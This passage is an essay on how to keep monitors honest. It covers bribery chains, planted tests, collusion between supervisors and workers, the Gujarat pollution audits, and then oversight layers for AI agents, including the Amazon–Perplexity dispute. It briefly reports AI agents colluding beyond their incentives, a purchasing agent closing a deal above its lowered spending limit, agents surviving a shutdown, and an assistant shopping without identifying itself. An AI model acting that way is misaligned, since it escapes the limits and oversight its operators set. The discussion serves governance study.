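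Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle is vulnerable to collusion because its members have indirect control over their own monitors. He adds that in practice people rarely monitor their own monitors, even indirectly. Ostrom's irrigation communities are an exception, since the guards answer to the farmers they patrol. These communities are also much larger than a circle of three, and a guard who made a deal with one farmer would still have to worry about the neighbour who lost water.

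Hurwicz's last example relies on ambition. The members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. These officials did not hold elective office, but many hoped to rise further, and the sting helped their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

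Hurwicz does not claim that self-interest always produces such a good result. If the judicial officials had shared in the bribes, a sting would have cost them that income and might have exposed them. Someone also has to reward officials for a successful sting. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2019) argues that only the promise of large future rewards deters high officials from abusing their power, and that their leader must make the promise credible. On this account, the chain of guardians ends with a leader whom the officials trust to reward them.

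### When every level takes bribes

A chain of guardians can deter some crime even if all of them are corrupt. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, pointed out that existing models of bribery had ignored a recursive problem. When a policeman bargains with an offender over a bribe, he has to consider that someone may catch him for taking it, and that he would then have to bargain over paying a bribe himself.

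Mishra (2000) uses a simple version of the model in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*. The farmer in the earlier example gains 100 from stealing water and faces a fine of 400, so an honest guard has to catch more than one theft in four to deter him. A corrupt guard lets him off for a bribe. In the model, they split the benefit of the deal equally, so the bribe is 200, and the guard now has to catch more than half of all thefts to deter the farmer. Bribery dilutes deterrence because the offender pays less than the sanction (Polinsky and Shavell 2001).

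Higher fines still deter theft, but only half as well. If the guard catches one theft in four, the fine has to exceed 800 instead of 400. A village could double its fines and leave its guards corrupt, but a poor farmer may be unable to pay 800.

The village could instead reward the guard for each thief he reports. The farmer would pay up to 400 to avoid the fine, so the reward has to exceed 400 to make the guard honest. Suppose the village also hires a supervisor who has an even chance of discovering a bribe. The guard then faces a fine of 400, but the supervisor is corrupt too and lets him off for 200. On average, taking a bribe now costs the guard 100, so he asks the farmer for more. The bribe rises from 200 to 250, and the farmer gives up stealing if the guard catches more than 40 percent of thefts. A reward of just over 300 is now enough to make the guard honest.

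Each additional level of corrupt supervisors would lower the necessary reward by less. If each supervisor faces the same odds and fine as the guard, a third official lowers the reward from 300 to 275, and an endless chain lowers it only to about 267. A single honest supervisor would lower it to 200. The table compares these arrangements with one in which two guards can catch the same farmer.

| Who else is watching | Reward needed to make the guard honest |
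|---|---|
| No one | 400 |
| One corrupt supervisor | 300 |
| An endless chain of corrupt supervisors | About 267 |
| A rival guard who may also catch the farmer | 240 |
| One honest supervisor | 200 |

The rival guard has an even chance of catching the same theft, but does not check the other guard's work. A farmer who has bribed one guard may have to pay again, so he offers the first guard less. The supervisors are a form of nested enforcement, and the rival guards are a form of polycentric enforcement. The result depends on Mishra's assumption that the rivals do not make deals with each other. If they shared their takings, they would act like a single guard who is harder to avoid.

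A heavier fine for theft also makes it harder to keep the guard honest. If the fine rises from 400 to 600, the farmer will pay more to escape it, and with one corrupt supervisor the necessary reward rises from 300 to 500. The village could avoid this by also raising the fine for taking bribes. Large rewards would also give guards more reason to invent thefts. In a later review, Mishra doubts that any one scheme can generally prevent both bribery and false reports.

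So far, the chance of catching someone has been fixed. When Mishra lets the officials decide how hard to look, crime never disappears completely, because an official who finds no offenders earns neither rewards nor bribes. He then stops looking, and crime becomes attractive again. Two rival guards take fewer bribes than a guard with a supervisor, but they duplicate each other's work and usually leave more crime. However, if the fine for taking bribes is very low, the supervisor earns too little from catching the guard to bother looking. In one numerical example, the guard and supervisor then deter no crime, while two rivals still deter some.

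### Why an endless chain can fail

Strulovici studied whether an unlimited supply of monitors would solve the problem. In his model, someone may commit a crime, and a monitor decides whether to investigate at a cost to himself. The monitor can then accuse the suspect, with or without evidence. If he does, another monitor decides whether to investigate the accusation and can accuse the first monitor of making it up, and so on. The process ends as soon as a monitor reports that he has found nothing. Every monitor cares only about his own payoff, and any monitor who discovers wrongdoing can take a bribe from the culprit to keep quiet.

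Two requirements then drive the payments upward. A monitor's reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the punishment that person faces, or the two of them will agree on a bribe. The punishment for a false accusation must also be large enough to outweigh the reward for making one. Suppose false accusers are punished 80 percent of the time. A reward of 100 then requires a punishment of at least 125 for a false accusation. The next monitor needs a reward of at least 125 for exposing a false accuser, which requires a punishment of more than 156. Twenty levels above the first monitor, the reward is over 8,600.

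No society can keep raising rewards forever. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes miss a guilty person, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully without collusion. Near the limit, monitors have no reason to investigate. The monitor just below them then has nothing to fear from making a false accusation, so he does not investigate either, and the same reasoning applies all the way down to the original crime.

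A long chain of accusations would be very unlikely in practice, but the mere possibility of one is enough to undo the incentives in the model. This result is harsher than Mishra's because his simpler model assumes that supervisors will catch some bribe-takers whether or not they have a reason to look. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, much as Hurwicz needed intervenors. An official who always investigated honestly would give the person below him a reason to be honest, so the chain could stop there.

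### Paying for an answer the employer already knows

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that keeps a self-interested monitor honest without another monitor above him. An earlier draft (Rahman, 2010) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night because she is too busy to do it herself. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he will report whichever result earns the bonus without looking. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money.

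To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob cannot tell which kind of night it is without counting the money.

Rahman's formal example has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working and monitoring each take effort, and resting is worth 1 to either man. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him to shirk, and Robinson does not know which instruction Friday received. Robinson earns money only if his report of what Friday did matches that instruction.

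Suppose that the owner tells Friday to work 90 percent of the time. Robinson's pay is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a correct report of "worked" and 1/0.1, or 10, for a correct report of "shirked". His options on a day when the owner asks him to monitor have these average values:

| What Robinson does | Value of resting | Average pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports what he sees | 0 | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 2 |
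| Rests and reports "worked" | 1 | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 2 |
| Rests and reports "shirked" | 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 |
| Rests after Friday reveals his instruction | 1 | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 3 |

As long as Friday keeps his instruction secret, Robinson does equally well whether he monitors or rests. Any higher pay makes monitoring strictly better, because Robinson collects twice as much on average when he looks as when he guesses. If the owner raises both payments by 10 percent, monitoring yields 2.2 and resting yields 2.1.

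Robinson does not have to monitor every day. If the owner asks him to monitor half the time, Friday earns 2 on a monitored day when he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he did. Neither man is paid on unmonitored days. Friday does not know which days are monitored, so working brings him 1 on average, the same as resting, and slightly higher pay would again make working the better choice.

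The owner loses some work whenever he tells Friday to shirk. He can do this less often, but then he has to pay Robinson more for each correct report of shirking. If Friday shirks one day in 100, Robinson has to earn 100 for noticing, and if he shirks one day in 1,000, Robinson has to earn 1,000. The owner cannot stop doing it altogether, because Robinson would then know the right answer without looking. Rahman suggests Friday could do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing the colour of his socks.

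The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that the monitor should own the business, so that he would profit from good monitoring. Rahman objects that a monitor who paid Friday out of his own pocket would save money by reporting that Friday had shirked. If the two would never meet again, the owner would have no reason to check Friday's work.

Rahman concedes that his contract is vulnerable to collusion. If Friday tells Robinson his instruction, Robinson earns 3 without any effort, as the last row of the table shows. Friday also gains, because he can rest on a day when he should be working and still be paid. Rahman replies that Robinson has no particular reason to believe Friday, and that Friday has no reason to tell him anything if Robinson won't believe it. He also describes different payments that give Friday no reason to tell Robinson the truth. But he admits that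 with only one worker, nothing can prevent Robinson from buying the information.

Rahman says a second worker, Saturday, would make it possible to rule out collusion. He also uses Saturday to keep the owner honest. In the simple contract, the owner could avoid paying by waiting for Robinson's report and then claiming to have given Friday the opposite instruction. Rahman at first assumes that everyone can verify the instructions afterwards. With two workers, he arranges for all the money to pass among Robinson, Friday and Saturday. The owner tells at most one worker to shirk. If Robinson's report is right, Robinson pays whoever worked. If Robinson is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other, and if he is wrong about both, he pays each of them a very large penalty. The owner neither pays nor receives anything, so he has no reason to lie and no one needs to monitor him.

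Rahman also answers the regress by considering shortcuts that no one can detect. If a monitor who cuts corners still reports as accurately as a careful one, whatever the workers do, his reports will still expose anyone who shirks. For example, Bob might find a quicker way to count the till that never misses a mismatch, and Ann does not need to know about it. If his shortcut sometimes misses one, her secret withdrawals will eventually reveal the problem. So the owner only needs to deter shortcuts that make the reports worse, and planted tests can detect those.

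A planted test is a violation that the monitor's employer stages to see whether the monitor reports it, so the employer already knows the right answer. Rahman gives many examples that predate his theory. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport screeners' displays and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, checks that workers are looking at images by occasionally including some whose quality is already known. An operator could test an AI monitor in the same way.

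Police departments have tested their officers too. In New York and Oakland, internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. Other investigators set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would demand payment for protection.

Many of these tests lead mainly to punishment for failure, while under Rahman's contract Robinson earns a reward for each correct report. The tests rely on the same secrecy as the contract, because a screener who could tell a planted bomb from a real one could pass every test and ignore the rest of the luggage. The examples show that employers find planted tests practical, but Rahman gives no figures on how much the tests improve monitoring.

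### Who punishes people who fail to punish?

Many groups have no owner who can plant tests or pay rewards, so their members have to punish one another. The group could punish members who leave this task to others, but someone would have to do that too, which starts another regress. *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) adapts Michihiro Kandori's classic 1992 model of social norms to show how a group with a finite number of members can avoid this regress.

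In Levine and Modica's model, the members sit in a circle and first decide whether to do their share of a common task. In the first round of audits, each member checks whether his neighbour on one side did his share, and punishes him if the evidence suggests he did not. In later rounds, each checks whether the same neighbour carried out his previous audit. This resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards, but Levine and Modica work out when watching makes people behave.

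A member who skips an audit must expect to lose at least as much as he saves. Suppose that an audit takes effort worth 10, the punishment is 100, and skipping an audit makes a bad report 50 percentage points more likely. If another round is certain to follow, a member who skips an audit saves 10 but loses 50 on average. The group can therefore decide at random whether to hold another round. A 20 percent chance is enough, because the expected loss is then 10, the same as the saving.

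The audits usually end quickly, but no one knows during a round whether it is the last. If members knew that the tenth round would be the last, they would skip it because no one would check whether they had done it. They would then have no reason to take part in the ninth round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. If each round has a 20 percent chance of being followed by another, the group needs 1.25 rounds on average once the first has begun. Levine and Modica find that a group should keep this probability as low as it can without losing the deterrent, because audits use resources and faulty evidence sometimes leads the group to punish innocent members.

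The scheme fails if audits are too expensive or too inaccurate. In the example, if skipping an audit raised the chance of a bad report by less than 10 percentage points, members would skip it even if another round were certain. Members must also expect one another to audit, because if no one audits, no one risks punishment for skipping, and each member does better to skip. The model therefore shows that a group can keep auditing going, but not how the auditing starts.

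Levine and Modica point to Ostrom's fieldwork as evidence that groups do need to punish those who fail to punish. Laboratory experiments suggest that punishment among equals can also do harm. *How can small groups put a stop to bad behaviour?*, a 2011 guest post on Naked Capitalism, describes experiments by Nikos Nikiforakis in which players could punish one another repeatedly. They took revenge and started feuds, which often made everyone worse off. The post argues that this is why small groups tend to appoint someone with authority instead, as apartment buildings do when a superintendent handles complaints. A superintendent makes feuds less likely, but the residents then have to make sure he does his job.

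Peer punishment can also enforce harmful norms. Levine and Modica mention criminal gangs, which may use physical abuse to discipline their members. A group of corrupt police officers could similarly punish anyone who reports a colleague, and anyone who refuses to join in the punishment. New York's internal investigators disrupted such groups by assigning honest officers to join them as informants, according to the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, whom Rahman quotes. There were only a few informants, but other officers knew they existed and could not be sure which colleagues would keep quiet.

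## When does it pay a monitor to side with those it watches?

A self-interested monitor will keep quiet about a violation if the violator's reward for silence exceeds the reward for reporting. The economist Jean Tirole modeled this bargain in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) and published the model the following year. In it, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sees things about the worker that the owner cannot, and the worker can reward the supervisor for hiding them. Tirole's examples of owner, supervisor and worker include a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter, as well as the economics profession, a doctoral adviser and a student.

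In one version, a worker makes parts, and the owner can see that they were delivered but not how many are faulty. A production engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer finds more faults. If they can make side deals, the worker can share his higher pay with an engineer who undercounts. Cutting the engineer's pay for faults as well would only give him his own reason to undercount. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports are worthless, and the owner is better off not hiring him.

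Tirole expected most side payments to be favours, not money. He found signs of them in the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Foremen there usually sided with their employees, and managers had trouble learning from the foremen what went on in the workshops. Favours are easier to exchange between people who expect to work together for years. Tirole thought this helped to explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why some civil servants move from post to post.

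A worker and supervisor can also strike a deal before the supervisor has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking.

### What it takes to outbid a bribe

*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000) gives a simple condition for keeping a regulator honest, in an appendix co-written with Mathieu Meleu. Suppose concealment is worth S to the regulated company, and each unit the company pays the regulator is worth k to him. The company will pay up to S for his silence, which is worth kS to him, so his reward for reporting must exceed kS.

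For example, suppose a government wants 100 units of water from a company whose costs are either 5 or 6 per unit. If the government can't tell which, it has to offer 6, because a high-cost company would refuse less. A low-cost company then keeps an extra 1 per unit, or 100 in total. A regulator who can prove that the cost is 5 threatens this profit, so S is 100. If the company has to disguise its bribe as a contract for the regulator's brother-in-law, and half the value is lost, k is 0.5. A bribe of 100 is then worth 50 to the regulator, so the government has to pay him more than 50 for the proof.

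The government still gains, since it pays about 50 to save 100. If the company could hand over cash without risk or waste, k would be 1 and the reward would use up the whole saving. This is the case for the corrupt guard in Mishra's basic model, whose reward has to exceed the thief's whole fine. For someone who gains nothing from a bribe, like Hurwicz's intervenors, k is zero. With a similar aim, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI overseers with no stake in the reward of the agents they watch.

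Anything that makes side payments harder lowers k, but companies have several ways to pay. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) consider companies that offer lenient officials well-paid future jobs, a practice that seems to be common in developed countries. A ban on gifts would not cover such offers.

The government can also reduce S. If it buys only 80 units from a company that claims high costs, a low-cost company gains only 80 by lying, and a reward of just over 40 is enough. But a company that really has high costs then supplies 20 fewer units than its customers need. In Laffont's model, the possibility of bribery leaves consumers and the company worse off, and only the regulator gains, even though no one pays a bribe.

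The condition assumes that the regulator can hide proof but cannot invent it. If he could invent it, he could also demand money from high-cost companies by threatening to accuse them falsely. *PROVE* (2026) uses a comparable safeguard for AI reviewers, whose reward depends on evidence that the environment has checked.

### Two monitors with the same evidence

Now suppose that two regulators hold the same proof and that a report from either is enough to expose the company. The company has to bribe both. It can spend up to 100 in total, which is 50 for each regulator, and a bribe of 50 is worth 25 to the regulator who takes it. If the government pays each regulator just over 25 for reporting, the company can't outbid it.

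This illustration assumes that both regulators are certain to have the proof, that both lose half of any bribe, and that the company pays them equally. It shows no saving yet, because two rewards of 25 cost as much as one of 50. Adding the second regulator saves money only if the two act separately and each must decide whether to sell his silence before he knows what the other has seen.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing regulatory tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. The result requires the regulators to offer deals that the company would accept whatever its costs. Under that condition, it still holds if the company's preferences or the order of events change.

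Laffont and Meleu's appendix contains a simpler version. Suppose there are ten low-cost water companies and two methods of investigation. Both methods find proof at four companies, each finds proof at one company that the other misses, and neither finds any at the remaining four. A single regulator who uses both methods finds proof at six companies. He needs just over 50 each time, about 300 in all.

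If the government gives each method to a different regulator, each finds proof at five companies. At four of the five, the other regulator has proof too, and if he reports it, the company won't pay for the first regulator's silence. A regulator can therefore expect to be paid 50 for silence at only one company in five, or 10 on average, so a reward of just over 10 is enough to make him report. The two regulators file ten reports, so the government pays about 100 instead of 300.

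But if each regulator expected the other to stay silent, a reward of 10 might not stop either of them from taking a bribe. Laffont's solution is to pay 50 for a report that only one regulator makes and nothing when both report. The total is still 100, since two companies produce a single report each, but a regulator who expects his colleague to stay silent now has a good reason to report.

The more the regulators' findings overlap, the less the government has to pay them to be honest. If they always found the same proof, neither could sell his silence while the other was reporting, and the reward needed to keep them honest would fall almost to zero. But the second regulator would then expose no company that the first had missed. A government that mainly fears bribery therefore needs regulators who can contradict each other, even though regulators who look in different places would find more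 violations.

### When another layer only adds someone to bribe

Laffont admits that these arguments have a major weakness because the regulators may collude with each other. Low rewards make this more tempting. When both regulators hold proof about a company, reporting earns them about 20 in total at the flat rate of 10 each, while a joint deal with the company is worth 50. If they can make that deal, the government must again offer the reward needed for a single regulator, and it must also pay a second salary.

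Laffont suggests that a government can make such deals harder by controlling what information each regulator gets. He warns against having regulators supervise each other, because they can then easily trade favours, as the guards in Hurwicz's circle could. He also reports an argument that specialised regulators are easier to capture. If so, dividing the work would raise k.

It also matters what a second monitor has the power to do. In the water example, either regulator alone could expose the company. If the government acted only when both reported, the company could escape by bribing just one. It could then spend the whole 100 on him, so each regulator would need a reward of over 50, and the government would have to pay over 100 in total. Similarly, in the Nepali village where three adults had to agree on a penalty, an offender needed to win over only one of them. If an appeals body can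 cancel fines, an offender who fails to bribe the guard can also try again there.

Honest mistakes also matter. Laffont draws on work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz that compares requiring approval from both of two fallible officials with requiring it from only one. Suppose that each official independently approves 10 percent of bad projects and rejects 10 percent of good ones. If both must approve, only 1 percent of bad projects get through, but 19 percent of good ones are rejected. If one approval is enough, 19 percent of bad projects get through and only 1 percent of good ones are rejected. Requiring both approvals is therefore better when bad projects are common or very harmful. The owner of a bad project may also have to bribe two people instead of one.

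Even the owner of a good project may have to bribe both officials if they can hold up honest applicants. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that independent officials who each demand a bribe produce too much corruption, which seems to be a reason to have a single office. Laffont calls this conclusion misleading because it doesn't account for the government changing the officials' pay in response.

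Mishra gives a numerical example of the choice between a supervisor and a rival guard. A theft is worth 15 to the thief and carries a fine of 16. An official earns 8 for reporting a thief, and the fine for taking a bribe is 20. The table shows the results if an official's full effort costs 2.

| | Guard with a supervisor | Two rival guards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a guard catches a given theft | 94% | 94% |
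| Caught thieves who bribe their way out | 85% | None |
| How often the potential thief steals | 25% | 40% |
| Total cost of the officials' effort | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Theft is more common with the rivals because each knows that the other may report the thief first and collect the reward, so it takes more thefts to make looking worthwhile. The guard with a supervisor takes many bribes, but each bribe is 16, the same as the fine, so bribery does not make theft cheaper. If bribery does no harm in itself, the supervisor is the better choice when a theft costs society more than about 3. For less harmful thefts, the rivals are better because the lower cost of their effort outweighs the harm from the extra theft.

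Mishra finds that adding a supervisor is worthwhile only when the harm from the crime is large and fines and rewards are limited. Without those limits, the village could pay a lone guard enough to keep him honest. If fines and rewards must be small, a lone guard may deter no one, and a supervisor can be worth his cost.

Paying for each report also gives an official a reason to seem lazy and corrupt, because he earns more, through rewards or bribes, when more people offend. Mishra suggests paying officials for low crime instead, which would give them a reason to seem vigilant. But where the employer can measure only the total, as with pollution from several factories, an inspector could demand money from a clean factory to report truthfully that it is clean.

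### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Employers do not always pay monitors as these models recommend. *Monitoring and Collusion* points out that auditors' fees should in theory depend on what they report, but that in practice their incentives come mainly from the threat of lawsuits. In many industries the company under audit also chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so it can make a legal side payment by renewing the auditor's contract for the next year.

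Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

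In interviews before the experiment, however, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors charging the low prices were probably, in some cases, not taking all the measurements. Skipping measurements saved the auditor work and the plant trouble, so the two did not need to agree on a bribe.

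The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
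- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Random assignment and central payment made it harder for the plant to reward a lenient auditor, which in Laffont's terms lowers k. The colleges acted as a second monitor, and the accuracy bonus rewarded honest reporting. Duflo and colleagues note that the repeat visits could serve the same purpose as the staged violations in Rahman's contract, since pollution varies too much for an auditor to guess the correct reading easily.

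The researchers had the same colleges secretly repeat readings at some of the other plants, which were audited under the old rules. In this comparison group, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file such a false report.

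The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement does not seem to come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under one set with its reports under the other. AI agents may not respond to incentives this quickly. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that their collusion can outlast the reward that started it.

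The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus improved accuracy further. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. If no one had checked their readings, auditors could have kept the higher fee and still taken side payments. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the checks. Random assignment would have helped little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements. By the researchers' estimate, doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by 26,000 rupees per audit, while the average payment rose by 21,000, so the higher fee was not simply a reward for honesty.

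When the researchers had pollution measured about six months after the last audits, it was also lower at plants under the new rules than at the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions were largest among plants with the highest readings. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most if an auditor reported honestly.

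## Which layers can enforce rules on AI agents, and what can each one do?

The auditors in Gujarat could report pollution but not stop it, because only the state regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Powers over AI agents are similarly divided. An operator can stop its own agent in seconds but has no control over anyone else's, while a regulator can fine companies across a country but may not learn of a breach for months.

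The lower layers control software and can often prevent breaches, while the higher ones mostly punish them. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, from enforcement, which detects and punishes one. If an AI agent that runs a building's heating orders a dangerous temperature, a separate system between the agent and the boiler can block the order. A penalty works only if the agent or its owner values what the penalty takes away.

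| Layer | What it can see | What it can do | Usual speed | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agents' instructions, messages and actions | Block an action, withdraw permissions, shut an agent down | Seconds | Regulators and courts |
| Developer | Use of its model through its own servers | Withdraw access to the model, retrain it | Minutes to months | Regulators and courts |
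| Platform | What agents do on its service, but not why | Block or slow agents, suspend accounts, cancel keys | Seconds to days | Regulators and courts |
| Payment network | Payments, and sometimes whether an agent made them | Refuse or reverse a payment | Seconds to weeks | Regulators and courts |
| Industry body | What its members report | Set standards, revoke identities it issued, expel members | Weeks to months | Its members and courts |
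| National regulator | What the law lets it demand | Fine companies, order a product off the market | Months to years | Courts and lawmakers |
| International arrangement | What governments choose to share | Warn governments and help them coordinate | Varies | Any government that declines to act |

### One authority, a shared framework or neither

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government.

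Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer uses several agents to process claims. The organisation can inspect all of its agents and shut any of them down. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate or adopt from a platform. Each organisation controls only its own agents, so interactions between organisations' agents depend on the common rules and the shared technology. In open environments, agents deal with strangers' agents on the public internet, and no authority governs them all. Reid and colleagues advise operators to treat every such stranger as a possible adversary.

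A platform can have rules and still belong to the open tier. Amazon has rules for agents, but Meta did not follow them, so Amazon has to treat Muse as it would an unknown visitor. Reid and colleagues likewise place customers in the open tier if a business can't rely on them to follow its terms.

For open environments, Reid and colleagues hope that operators will voluntarily adopt common standards for identity and reputation, and that others will build the public infrastructure to support them. They call this polycentric governance, although the Ostroms' term also covers independent bodies that can compel people, such as police departments. Little of this infrastructure exists yet. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Much of their advice about agents from different organisations therefore rests on simulations,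 security demonstrations and analogies with financial markets.

### Operators and developers

An operator can see more of an agent's conduct than anyone else. The operator can log every instruction, message and action, and can require a person's approval before the agent spends a large sum.

These powers fail if they do not reach the agent in time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. By then the agent is partway through a several-day negotiation. It checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to turn to the marketplace's dispute process. Shutting down an agent can fail in a similar way, because any agents it started to help it may keep running unless the shutdown order reaches them too.

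Requiring human approval also works less well as the number of requests grows, because tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and testing whether reviewers catch known bad requests slipped into the queue. Airport screeners are tested in a similar way, with fake bombs shown on their displays.

The developer can close a single operator's account, or act against many operators at once by withdrawing access to its model, which also penalizes any honest operators who depend on it. Neither measure works once the developer has released the model for anyone to download, because operators can run it on their own computers. The developer also lacks context, so a request to compare headphone prices looks much the same whether the agent is shopping for a customer or fixing prices for a seller.

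### Amazon against Perplexity

A platform can observe agents from many operators and block them without anyone else's permission. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity illustrates the extent of this power and how courts can respond to it.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's assistant, which can shop for the user, visited the store anyway, without the text that would have identified it as an AI agent. Amazon detected and blocked it for a time. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the identifying text.

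Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking statute and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider whether AI agents acting for users can legally access platforms.

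The Ninth Circuit based its decision on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so it was the shopper who accessed the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. They did not decide whether a company that controlled its agent more closely could be liable, or whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

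On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse. Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and now relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

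Amazon blocked Muse in an evening, but after 13 months in court it has no final judgment against Perplexity. So far the courts have limited Amazon's power to have outsiders punished, but not its power to keep them out. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. But those terms let Amazon act against the shopper, for instance by closing the account, even though the agent's vendor chose not to identify the agent. This differs from Valencia, where the farmer who opened the gate paid the fine.

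Amazon also competes with the agents it keeps out, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025. Perplexity has called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents that can't see Amazon's advertising. Amazon cites security, among other reasons. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Valencia's water court handles such conflicts of interest by excluding the syndic whose canal is involved, whereas Amazon itself makes the rule, judges the breach and carries out the block.

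People who lose access to a platform by mistake may have trouble reaching anyone who can overrule the platform. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that users can often appeal only through more AI.

Payment networks may partly solve the problem of undeclared agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders at two banks authorise an AI agent to make purchases. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the payment. But the agent is identified only at the checkout, after it has browsed the site. An agent could also avoid being identified by typing in a card number as a person would.

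### Moltbook, a platform for agents

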